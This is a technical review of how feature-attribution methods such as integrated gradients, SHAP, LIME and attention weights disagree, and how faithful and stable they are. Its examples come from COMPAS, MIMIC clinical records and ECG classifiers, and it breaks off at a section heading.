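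For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad but disagreed strongly with gradient × input and IG, which agreed strongly with each other. This split follows from the definitions, because only gradient × input and IG multiply the gradient by the input's value or its distance from a baseline.

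Feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement on COMPAS were somewhat higher than the other scores, but their baselines are also higher. The researchers compared the top five of seven features, and any two such lists must share at least three features. Feature agreement therefore cannot fall below 0.6, and it would average 0.71 by chance.

On the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words, meaning that they placed more than nine in ten of those words differently. This was still better than chance, since the 11 words were a quarter of an average text and random rankings would score about 0.02. Agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the larger number of possible rankings. A raw score from a classifier with seven inputs is not comparable with one from a classifier with thousands.

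In a separate online study, 25 researchers and data scientists compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. They judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP most often and gradient × input least often. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, which tests only whether it is plausible. Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and only two proposed using a measure such as fidelity to the model.

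### Putting attention, IG and edits on one scale

The six measures require two lists of scores for the same features. Attention weights, integrated gradients and counterfactual edits do not supply such lists directly, so comparing them takes several conversions, each of which discards information.

Researchers usually start by pooling the scores by segment. A program marks where each wave begins and ends, and the researchers add up the scores inside each segment, separately for each lead. With six segments and 12 leads, this gives 72 features. If each attention token covers all the leads, its weight can't be divided between them, so the comparison can use only six features, one per segment.

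Pooling hides where in the segment the scores fell and, if the researcher also combines heartbeats, which beat they came from. It also hides the reason for the score. *Signal or noise*, a study of attribution methods for ECG classifiers, points out that a T wave could be highlighted because of its height, its shape or the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. In AF, the irregular rhythm is a relation between beats, so it belongs to no single segment. A patient in AF also has no P wave for the program to mark, so the researcher has to estimate where it would have been.

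The ranking also depends on how scores are pooled. Suppose a QRS complex covers 50 samples with an average score of 0.004 and a TP segment covers 150 samples with an average of 0.002. The QRS complex ranks higher by average, but the TP segment ranks higher by sum, at 0.3 versus 0.2. Signed scores can also cancel. A QRS complex with 0.30 in one half and −0.28 in the other has a sum of only 0.02. Adding absolute values gives 0.58, but it loses IG's completeness, the property that scores sum to the change in the prediction.

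Coarser features may also raise agreement. On photographs, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, but 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. The two pairs differ in method as well as feature size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feature size. An ECG study could isolate it by measuring agreement between the same two maps by sample and then by segment.

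The next conversion is to drop the signs from IG scores, because attention weights have none. Treating every attention weight as positive instead would reduce sign agreement to a count of how many of IG's top scores are positive. But dropping the signs can hide a complete reversal. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two explanations whose scores have a Spearman correlation of 1.00 when ranked by size alone, but a Pearson correlation of −0.83 when the signs are kept. In a heart signal, this could mean that one map treats a segment as evidence for AF and the other treats it as evidence against.

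A researcher can convert a counterfactual edit into a set of changed segments, as in the example above, by listing every segment that changed by more than a chosen threshold. The list omits how large each change was and whether the classifier responded to it. Timing is also a problem, because if the edit moves a heartbeat 50 milliseconds later, a sample-by-sample comparison shows a large change at both the old and new positions, even though the beat has the same shape.

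The alternative is a probability change for each segment. The researcher copies one edited segment $s$ into the original signal, runs the classifier and records

$$\Delta_s = F(x) - F(x \text{ with segment } s \text{ taken from } x^*)$$

This gives signed scores that the researcher can rank, but it separates changes that may only have an effect together. In the toy classifier $F = a + b - ab$, a missing P wave and an irregular rhythm both score 0. The reverse test starts from the fully edited signal and restores one finding at a time. Each finding then raises the output from 0 to 1, so it scores 1. Roughly, the first test measures whether a finding is necessary for the prediction, and the reverse test measures whether it is sufficient. The average of the two scores is 0.5 for each finding, which matches IG in this case. In a real ECG, copying a single segment can also leave a jump in the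 trace at each end of the segment, which may affect the classifier's output.

### When a difference is a disagreement

Even after these conversions, the three lists may measure different things. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, repeated the COMPAS comparison and found the same low agreement. They attribute it mainly to differences in how the methods measure effects rather than differences in their quality.

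Their simulation shows that changing the baseline alone can reverse the ranking of two variables. The outcome is $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, where $X_1$ averages 0 and $X_2$ averages 2. For a case with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2.1$, and a model that has learned the formula perfectly, IG with a baseline of zero gives these two variables scores of 1 and 2.1, so $X_2$ ranks higher. With the average values as the baseline, the scores are 1 and 0.1, so $X_1$ ranks higher. The model, input and method are the same, but the first pair of scores measures what each variable contributes, and the second measures how far that contribution departs from its average. Researchers make the same choice when they use a flat line or a resting ECG as the baseline in an ECG study.

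Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function (the rule for what it means for a feature to be absent), a baseline, a path and a way of perturbing the input. Before reporting a disagreement, they would check that both methods explain the same output number over the same features, then compare value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error by rerunning it with more computation. They count a difference as substantive only if it remains when all of this matches.

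*GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement differently. It requires two explanations to address the same behaviour of the model and to score the same kind of thing, such as single features. Differences that arise from how the methods mask features or handle interactions then count as disagreements. Sarpong and Commey would attribute a difference in masking to the researcher's choices.

Sarpong and Commey describe attention as a partial attribution at best. It fails the first of their checks because raw attention weights do not refer to any particular output. By their standard, the conflict between attention and IG in the electrogram study is not evidence about how the classifier recognises AF.

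Comparing unlike methods can be informative, so their principle goes too far if it rules out learning from any such comparison. If a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, IG's score for an input equals the change in the output when an edit sets that input to its baseline value. If the two numbers differ, the inputs must interact. In the toy classifier, IG's 0.5 and the single edit's 0 differ because of the term $-ab$, which makes the two findings redundant. This gap is informative because the two methods are mathematically guaranteed to match when inputs don't interact. No similar guarantee exists for raw attention weights.

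### Agreement without truth

High agreement does not guarantee that the explanations are correct, either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, including IG and SHAP. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

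The problem arises even in a model with one input. Suppose that input is the height of the ST segment, with a baseline of 0 mm and a patient value of 2 mm. Model A's probability of a heart attack rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.6 over this range. Model B's probability also starts at 0.1, but it rises to 0.9 at 1 mm and then falls to 0.6 at 2 mm. Completeness requires a score of 0.5 in both cases, the difference between 0.6 and 0.1. A doctor therefore can't tell from the score whether a slightly higher ST segment would raise the probability, as in model A, or lower it, as in model B.

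Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. For any two ways a model could behave near the patient's value of an input, there are two models that behave in those ways and receive the same score for it. Suppose a user relies on the score to decide which behaviour is present. The sensitivity and specificity of that decision, taken over all the models in question, satisfy

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

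A coin toss meets this bound exactly, so the user is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of models includes piecewise linear functions, which is true of moderately sized neural networks.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for models trained on real data. To check, the researchers trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the datasets contained heart signals, which have far more inputs than the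 tabular data did.

In the models that the theorem's proof constructs, every complete and linear method gives the input in question the same score, provided that the methods use the same baseline. IG and SHAP would agree perfectly on that input, yet the user would still have to guess how the model behaves. This conclusion is different from, and more worrying than, Sarpong and Commey's interpretation that the theorem proves disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

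Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs, which amounts to a large set of counterfactual edits. Assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A doctor who wants to know whether the prediction would change with the ST segment can test this directly with edits, but not with an IG score.

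Methods can also agree on a feature that has no connection with the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists IG, SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give credit to suppressor variables, which are statistically unrelated to the outcome but help the model by cancelling noise. Suppose one electrode records the heart plus electrical noise and another records only the noise. A good classifier subtracts the second from the first, so all four methods can mark the second electrode as important. The classifier does use that electrode, but a doctor would be wrong to take the methods' agreement as a clue to the disease.

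Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that developers can raise agreement on purpose. They trained neural networks on three tables of six or seven features with two goals, accurate predictions and similar explanations from the gradient and IG. A setting $\lambda$ controls how much weight the second goal gets. The measure of similarity is

$$\mu s + (1 - \mu) p$$

where $s$ is the Spearman correlation between the two explanations, $p$ is the Pearson correlation and $\mu$ was usually 0.75. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and IG rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training had not used, rose from 56% to 79%. More agreement cost some accuracy, though the networks still did better than linear models. On data about electricity prices, the cost was less than two percentage points.

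Agreement might have risen because the explanations no longer carried any information, so the researchers added random features with no predictive value. LIME placed at least one of them in its top five for 11.8% of the electricity predictions after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. The explanations had therefore not become arbitrary, but this test does not show whether they weigh the useful features correctly. Training for agreement also made the networks behave more like linear models. Because the training changed the model, the higher agreement does not support any explanation of the original one.

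## Attention and gradients in models of clinical notes and hospital records

In 2019, researchers compared attention weights with gradients in models that read medical notes. They found only a modest match and advised against using the weights as explanations. In 2026, Fan and colleagues tested six explanation methods on hospital records, and the one that scored best multiplies attention by gradients. Their benchmark did not include raw attention weights, so its result does not necessarily contradict the 2019 advice.

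### Attention weights in models of medical notes

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this on film reviews, news and discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients. The two clinical tasks were to predict whether a summary carries the billing code for diabetes and whether a patient's anaemia is acute or chronic. The summaries average 1,858 words for diabetes and 2,188 for anaemia.

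The main model is simpler than a transformer. A recurrent network (a bidirectional LSTM) reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ at each word $t$. A single attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the predicted probability is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

Here $\theta$ is a vector that the model learns, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The prediction therefore depends on a weighted average of the numbers $s_t$, one for each word.

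Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with plain gradients and leave-one-out scores, but did not test integrated gradients. They calculated the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output after deleting a word, which is a small counterfactual edit. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.38 means that 69% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings.

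*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the comparison on five more tasks. Three use notes from MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, or which of 25 acute conditions a patient has. The other two use records from Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications after hip or knee surgery. The table gives the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients for each of the seven tasks, with the negative class first (for anaemia, acute before chronic).

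| Task | Recurrent model | Model without mixing between words |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anaemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| Readmission | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Death within a year | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.24 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
| 25 acute conditions | 0.24 | 0.89 |

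Attention matched leave-one-out scores about as well as it matched gradients, with a $\tau$ of 0.38 to 0.44 for diabetes and anaemia. The correlation was statistically significant for every medical note, but the notes are so long that even a weak correlation would be significant. Across all of Jain and Wallace's datasets, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

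The last column of the table suggests a cause. In that model, each $h_t$ depends only on word $t$, so a weight on $h_t$ is a weight on that word. In the recurrent model, $h_t$ can hold information from anywhere in the note, as can the later layers of a transformer. Some of the higher agreement in the simpler model follows from how the gradient is calculated. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradient for word $t$ in this model is $\alpha_t$ times another factor, so both rankings depend on $\alpha_t$. Leave-one-out scores have no such formula, but they also agreed better with attention in the simpler model.

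Kendall's $\tau$ may also overstate the disagreement because it counts every pair of words equally, even though most words in a long summary hardly matter and their order is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that the same noise should have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores. They leave open the possibility that attention and gradients agree on the few top-ranked words, which are the ones a doctor would look at.

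### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested whether a model's predictions depend on its attention weights. They shuffled each note's weights among its words 100 times, kept the rest of the model fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. Across their datasets, many predictions barely changed, even when a few words had held most of the attention.

They then searched for an "adversarial" set of weights $\alpha'$ that differs as much as possible from the original but changes the output by no more than 0.01:

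$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\alpha') - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \leq 0.01$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. The search often found new weights with a JSD close to this maximum. A heatmap of these weights would highlight different words for nearly the same prediction.

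Positive predictions of diabetes were an exception in both tests. Shuffling the weights changed them a lot, and the search found only weights close to the original. Jain and Wallace suggest this is because a few words are near-certain signs of diabetes. In the formula above, those words would have a high $s_t$, so moving weight away from them would lower the average. In a summary with no sign of diabetes, $s_t$ is low everywhere, so any weights give a low probability. Attention may therefore be a better guide to why the model predicted diabetes than to why it did not.

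In the five tasks on clinical notes, Jain and colleagues found that both kinds of change left most predictions about the same. They also replaced the learned attention weights with weights from a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word in the vocabulary one fixed coefficient. Words with large coefficients, positive or negative, got large weights. For death within a year, the swap lowered the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 0.83 to 0.80. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. The AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for knee surgery and fell most for the 25 acute conditions, from 0.86 to 0.81.

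Attention improved these models' predictions. Without an attention layer, the AUC for death within a year was only 0.74, and performance fell similarly on the other tasks. The recurrent models needed some way to emphasise relevant words, but weights quite different from the learned ones could often work too.

### Whether altered weights are a fair test

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention correlates poorly with the other scores, but they object to the tests with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights for each text separately, so they did not show that a single model would produce all of them. This method also leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the weights, because a diabetes summary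 has 1,858 of them on average and they only have to combine into one number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also dispute what the tests would prove. They argue that attention offers *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one, so finding a second set of weights does not make the first one false. This standard is reasonable for a plausible explanation, but they concede that it makes sense to require a faithful explanation to be unique. If a model can give the same prediction with very different weights, one cannot tell from the weights alone how it gets from input to output.

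"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes fairer tests of attention as an explanation and applies them to the diabetes and anaemia data. The simplest test gives every word the same weight throughout training. If accuracy doesn't suffer, the model didn't need attention, so altering its weights can't show whether attention explains its predictions. With equal weights, the F1 score (which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia. Attention therefore helped somewhat in both tasks, whereas it made almost no difference in two news tasks.

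Next they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It varied a lot for negative diabetes cases, which makes the adversarial weights for those cases less remarkable. Two equally good copies of a classifier can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same patient.

Their main test trains a whole second model to imitate the first one's predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimises

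$$D(\hat{y}', \hat{y}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha' \,\|\, \alpha)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two predictions, KL is another measure of how far apart the weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. One set of parameters now has to produce the weights for every patient. On diabetes, such a model kept an F1 of 0.775 with an average JSD of 0.41 from the original weights. On anaemia it reached 0.942 with a JSD of 0.48. Pushing the JSD on diabetes to 0.65 lowered F1 to 0.690, below the score with equal weights. Jain and Wallace's search had thus exaggerated how freely attention can vary, but even under stricter rules a model could make nearly the same predictions with substantially different heatmaps.

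Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that the original weights are still more meaningful than the adversarial ones. They used each set as fixed weights in a simple network that processes every word separately. On diabetes, this network reached an F1 of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the adversarial weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The diabetes result is limited evidence, because the adversarial weights came from the extreme version of the adversary, whose own F1 had already fallen to 0.690. The anaemia adversary kept its accuracy, and its weights worked as well in the simple network as the original ones (0.932 and 0.931). The results on film reviews support their argument better. That adversary also kept its accuracy, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with its weights, compared with 0.905 with the originals.

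The reply weakens the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but it does not challenge their low correlation with gradients, which is the part of the 2019 work that measures agreement between methods.

### Weighting attention by gradients

Later methods tried to improve attention-based explanations by adding information from the rest of the network. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that raw weights leave out the value vectors and every other part of the network. Attention rollout also gives the same map whichever diagnosis the user asks about. The 2020 method combines gradients with relevance scores that it passes back through the layers from the output. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) presents a simpler version that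 uses the attention weights themselves instead of these scores. Fan and colleagues cite the 2020 paper, but PyHealth, the software library in which they released their code, follows the 2021 version.

The program first runs the model on a patient's record and stores the table of attention weights $A$ from every head in every layer. It then computes the gradient of the chosen output with respect to each weight, written $\nabla A$. Within each layer, it multiplies every weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

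$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } (\nabla A \odot A)^+$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die, and one attention head gives a weight of 0.6 to a vitamin prescription and 0.4 to a high lactate result. If the gradients are 0.05 and 0.90, the products are 0.03 and 0.36, so gradient-weighted attention ranks the lactate result above the vitamin prescription, reversing the order given by raw attention.

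To combine the layers, the program keeps a table $R$ that records how much each position draws on each input token. $R$ starts as the identity matrix because at first every position holds only its own token. For each layer, from the first to the last, the program updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

The product $\bar{A}R$ accounts for the mixing in earlier layers, and adding the old $R$ accounts for the connections that carry each vector past the attention layer unchanged. Many transformers predict from a special classification token, and that token's row of $R$ gives the final scores.

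The gradient brings in the value vectors. If a layer's output is $o = \sum_j w_j v_j$, then

$$w_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial o} \cdot (w_j v_j)$$

The product is gradient × input applied inside the network, and it gives a first-order estimate of how much position $j$'s share of the layer's output contributes to the prediction. In Jain and Wallace's model, it equals $\alpha_t s_t$, the word's own term in the sum that determines the probability, times a factor that is the same for every word. A heavily weighted word with an $s_t$ near zero would therefore score close to zero. Removing negative products means that the map omits evidence that lowers the probability.

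### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Fan and colleagues judged each method by its faithfulness, using two scores that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when a program removes the entries that an explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is the fall when the program keeps only those entries. Let $x_q$ be the top $q$ percent of the record $x$ and let $F$ be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Averaged over five cut-offs, the scores are

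$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_q \big[F(x) - F(x \setminus x_q)\big]$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_q \big[F(x) - F(x_q)\big]$$

with $q$ = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Fan and colleagues combined them as comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). If a prediction of 0.90 falls to 0.30 without the top entries and to 0.80 with only those entries, comprehensiveness is 0.60, sufficiency is 0.10 and the combined score is 0.54.

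Both scores depend on how an entry is removed. PyHealth sets it to zero by default. An IG map with an all-zero baseline measures importance relative to zero too, which could give it an advantage. Like other removal tests, both scores can also mislead when entries are redundant or when the altered record resembles no real patient.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes how a developer can also inflate the scores on purpose without changing a model's accuracy. On articles about clinical trials, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 stayed at 58.2%. A high score therefore depends partly on how a model reacts to damaged inputs, though nobody has suggested that Fan and colleagues' models behave like this.

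### Six methods on MIMIC-IV records

The benchmark uses MIMIC-IV, a newer hospital database. Its records are sequences of diagnosis codes and laboratory results with the time between them, instead of written notes. The models predict death, length of stay or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each task, Fan and colleagues trained a recurrent network called StageNet, a transformer, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet.

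That makes nine pairs of model and task. Gradient-weighted attention could run on only six because it needs an attention layer. The other methods were IG with 50 steps, KernelSHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT and GIM. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network layer by layer, and GIM adjusts the gradients to account for parts of a transformer that compensate for one another. A random ranking was the control. The researchers explained only about 1,000 randomly chosen samples because KernelSHAP and LIME are slow.

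| Method | Pairs won against the random ranking | Pairs won against IG |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| IG | 9 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than a random ranking in three of the nine pairs, so users can't assume that either method's map will be better than chance on a new hospital model. DeepLIFT did worse than random only on models with attention, which Fan and colleagues attribute to DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer rules.

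The evidence that gradient-weighted attention is more faithful than IG is much weaker. If the two methods were equally good, a given one would still win at least four of six comparisons about a third of the time. Win counts also don't show the margins, and Fan and colleagues note that IG was never far behind the best method. Gradient-weighted attention did poorly on the transformer for length of stay, which was right only 24% of the time, compared with 58 to 59% for the other two models. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor training. But a faithful method should explain a poor model as well as a good one, since a hospital might use explanations to find out why a model performs poorly.

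The difference in speed is clearer. Gradient-weighted attention took about a fifteenth as long as IG, largely because IG computes a gradient at each of its 50 steps. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. IG was 36% faster than LIME, so it would take roughly 41 hours, and gradient-weighted attention about 3. Speed already affects which explanations people see. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports choosing IG over SHAP and deletion tests because those methods require more model runs as a patient's history gets longer.

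### Why the two results do not conflict

Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is a faithful guide "when leveraged properly". Their benchmark can't show how much attention contributes, because they tested neither raw attention weights nor the same gradients without the weights. The 2019 studies tested raw weights, whereas the successful 2026 method multiplies those weights by gradient information, which they lacked. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) applies a similar combination to text. It uses AttInGrad, which multiplies attention by the size of gradient × input scores, to find the passages in discharge summaries that support a billing code.

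DeYoung and colleagues scored raw attention for comprehensiveness on recurrent models of text. In one task, the model reads an article about a clinical trial and decides whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. Attention had a comprehensiveness of −0.002, about the same as random scores (−0.001), while plain gradients had 0.046. Yet attention was far better at picking out the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, scoring 0.506 against 0.016 for gradients on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model was weak, with an F1 of 0.429, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But gradients were also more comprehensive than attention in the other six tasks. These results fit the 2019 findings and suggest that raw attention would have done worse than the gradient-weighted version on hospital records, though nobody has shown that on MIMIC-IV.

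The benchmark also doesn't show whether its two best methods agree with each other, because two maps can get the same scores while ranking different entries highest. Suppose a model predicts a probability of 0.90 from a record with 20 entries. Ten are abnormal results that contribute 0.09 each, and the other ten have no effect. One map ranks five of the abnormal results highest, and another map ranks the other five highest. Removing either group of five lowers the probability to 0.45, and so does keeping only that group. With a cut-off at five entries, both maps therefore get 0.45 for comprehensiveness and for sufficiency, and no other choice of five entries could do better.

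Gradient-weighted attention and IG may well agree better than raw attention and gradients did in 2019, because both use gradients. Fan and colleagues explained the same samples with every method, so they could calculate a rank correlation between the maps without training anything new. They would have to decide how to handle IG's negative scores, because a normal lactate result that strongly lowers the predicted risk of death could rank first by absolute IG score and tie for last by gradient-weighted attention.

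## Twelve attribution methods on the same ECG classifiers

Fan and colleagues tested faithfulness but not agreement. *Signal or noise*, a March 2026 study from the University Medical Center Utrecht, tested both on ECG classifiers. Bauke Arends and colleagues applied 12 attribution methods to 90 neural networks. Closely related methods gave nearly identical maps, while the maps from unrelated methods had little in common. Tests of the individual methods gave conflicting results, with SmoothGrad doing best on two tests but ranking among the three weakest on another.

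### Ninety networks and 1.5 million maps

The hospital recorded 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients between 1997 and 2020. The ECG machine's software aligned the beats in each ten-second trace and combined them into one representative beat, called the median beat. Median beats contain less noise and make maps easier to compare, but they remove the rhythm. A network that detects AF from a median beat can't use irregular RR intervals, so it has to rely on the missing P wave and other details of shape.

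The networks covered nine diagnoses: normal (sinus) rhythm, slow sinus rhythm, fast sinus rhythm, AF, first-degree AV block (a long PR interval), right and left bundle branch block (late activation of one ventricle), low QRS voltage, and a thickened left ventricle. For each diagnosis, the researchers trained a yes-or-no classifier ten times from different random starting weights. All 90 networks shared a 22-layer convolutional design that takes eight leads as input. The average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis.

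The maps explain far fewer ECGs than the networks were trained on. The test set had 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients, so applying 12 methods to 90 networks gives about 1.46 million maps. Maps from later experiments presumably take the total past the 1.5 million that the study reports. Only 88 of the test ECGs showed AF, and only 37 had low QRS voltage.

### Agreement between the methods

Raw gradients jump from one sample to the next, so the researchers first smoothed each map with a Savitzky–Golay filter. The filter fits a cubic curve to 31 neighbouring samples and replaces the middle one with the value of the curve at that point. At 500 samples a second, the window covers 62 milliseconds, less than a typical P wave. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between two maps of the same ECG and the same network:

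$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(b_t - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \sum_t (b_t - \bar{b})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two maps' scores at the same point, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the maps' average scores. The calculation covers all time points and leads and gives one number per ECG. The researchers averaged these numbers over retrainings and diagnoses. Unlike the measures of Krishna and colleagues, Pearson correlation uses the size of the scores, so a few tall peaks can dominate it. Spearman correlation gave similar results.

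| Group | Methods | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to small changes | Saliency, SmoothGrad, gradient × input | Highest for saliency and SmoothGrad, while gradient × input matched neither |
| Contribution relative to a baseline | IG, IG with SmoothGrad, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT, DeepLiftSHAP, Shapley sampling | From 0.34 for DeepLiftSHAP to 0.96 for IG with SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP |
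| Activation of internal features | Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | Below 0.10, except 0.37 for the two guided methods |

The correlation of 0.96 between IG with SmoothGrad and GradientSHAP is unsurprising, because both average gradients at noisy points between a baseline and the input. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the Grad-CAM map. Correlations between groups were low, except that gradient × input correlated moderately with the contribution methods. Krishna and colleagues found the same split on COMPAS, and the definitions of the methods probably explain it here too.

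Some of the low agreement may come from the signs of the scores. The researchers used the Captum library, which returns saliency as absolute values by default, whereas IG scores can be negative. Suppose IG gives four samples the scores 2, −2, 0 and 0, and saliency gives them 2, 2, 0 and 0. Both methods highlight the same two samples equally strongly, yet their Pearson correlation is 0. A low correlation between saliency and IG could therefore mean that they highlight different waves, or that they highlight the same waves but only IG keeps the sign. Repeating the comparison with absolute values for every method would separate these cases.

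### Stability across retraining

The ten networks for each diagnosis differed only in their random starting weights. To measure stability, the researchers correlated the maps that one method produced for the same ECG on different copies of the network. Guided Grad-CAM was the least stable, with an average correlation of 0.29, and SmoothGrad was the most stable, with 0.82. The abstract's range of 0.41 to 0.65 covers only "most methods" and excludes these two.

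The average over all methods was 0.52. That is consistent with the range, since the ten methods between the extremes would have to average 0.51. It is inconsistent with the averages for single diagnoses, which are all higher, from 0.54 for low QRS voltage and a thickened ventricle to 0.62 for first-degree AV block. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion that stability was moderate.

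On a single network, GradientSHAP and IG with SmoothGrad matched each other better than any method matched itself across two copies of the network. A hospital using either of these two methods would therefore see its heatmaps change more if it retrained the classifier than if it switched to the other method. Switching between methods from different groups would usually change the heatmaps more than retraining would.

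Arends and colleagues treat the methods' moderate stability as a weakness. They cite implementation invariance, a principle Sundararajan and colleagues proposed when they introduced IG, and take it to mean that functionally equivalent models should have similar maps. But Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent only if they return the same output for every input. Two networks can both have an AUC above 0.95 without being close to equivalent, because they can rank the test patients similarly while relying on different features.

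For example, one copy might detect AF from the missing P wave in lead II and another from the missing P wave in lead V1. Both could classify every test ECG correctly, because AF removes the P wave from both leads. Faithful maps would highlight lead II for one copy and V1 for the other, so their correlation would be low even though both were right. IG, calculated exactly and with a fixed baseline, gives identical maps for networks that compute the same function, so if its maps of two copies differ, the copies must compute different functions.

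Low stability is therefore not evidence that a map misrepresents its own network, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use maps to learn about a disease, one of the uses that worries the researchers. They acknowledge that different starting weights can lead to different but equally valid solutions. Even for normal sinus rhythm, where they expected only a few segments to matter, the average correlation was 0.57. Making the same small edits to an ECG and running all ten copies on it could help find the source of the instability. If the copies responded differently to the edits, at least some of the instability would come from the networks.

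### Maps from networks with random weights

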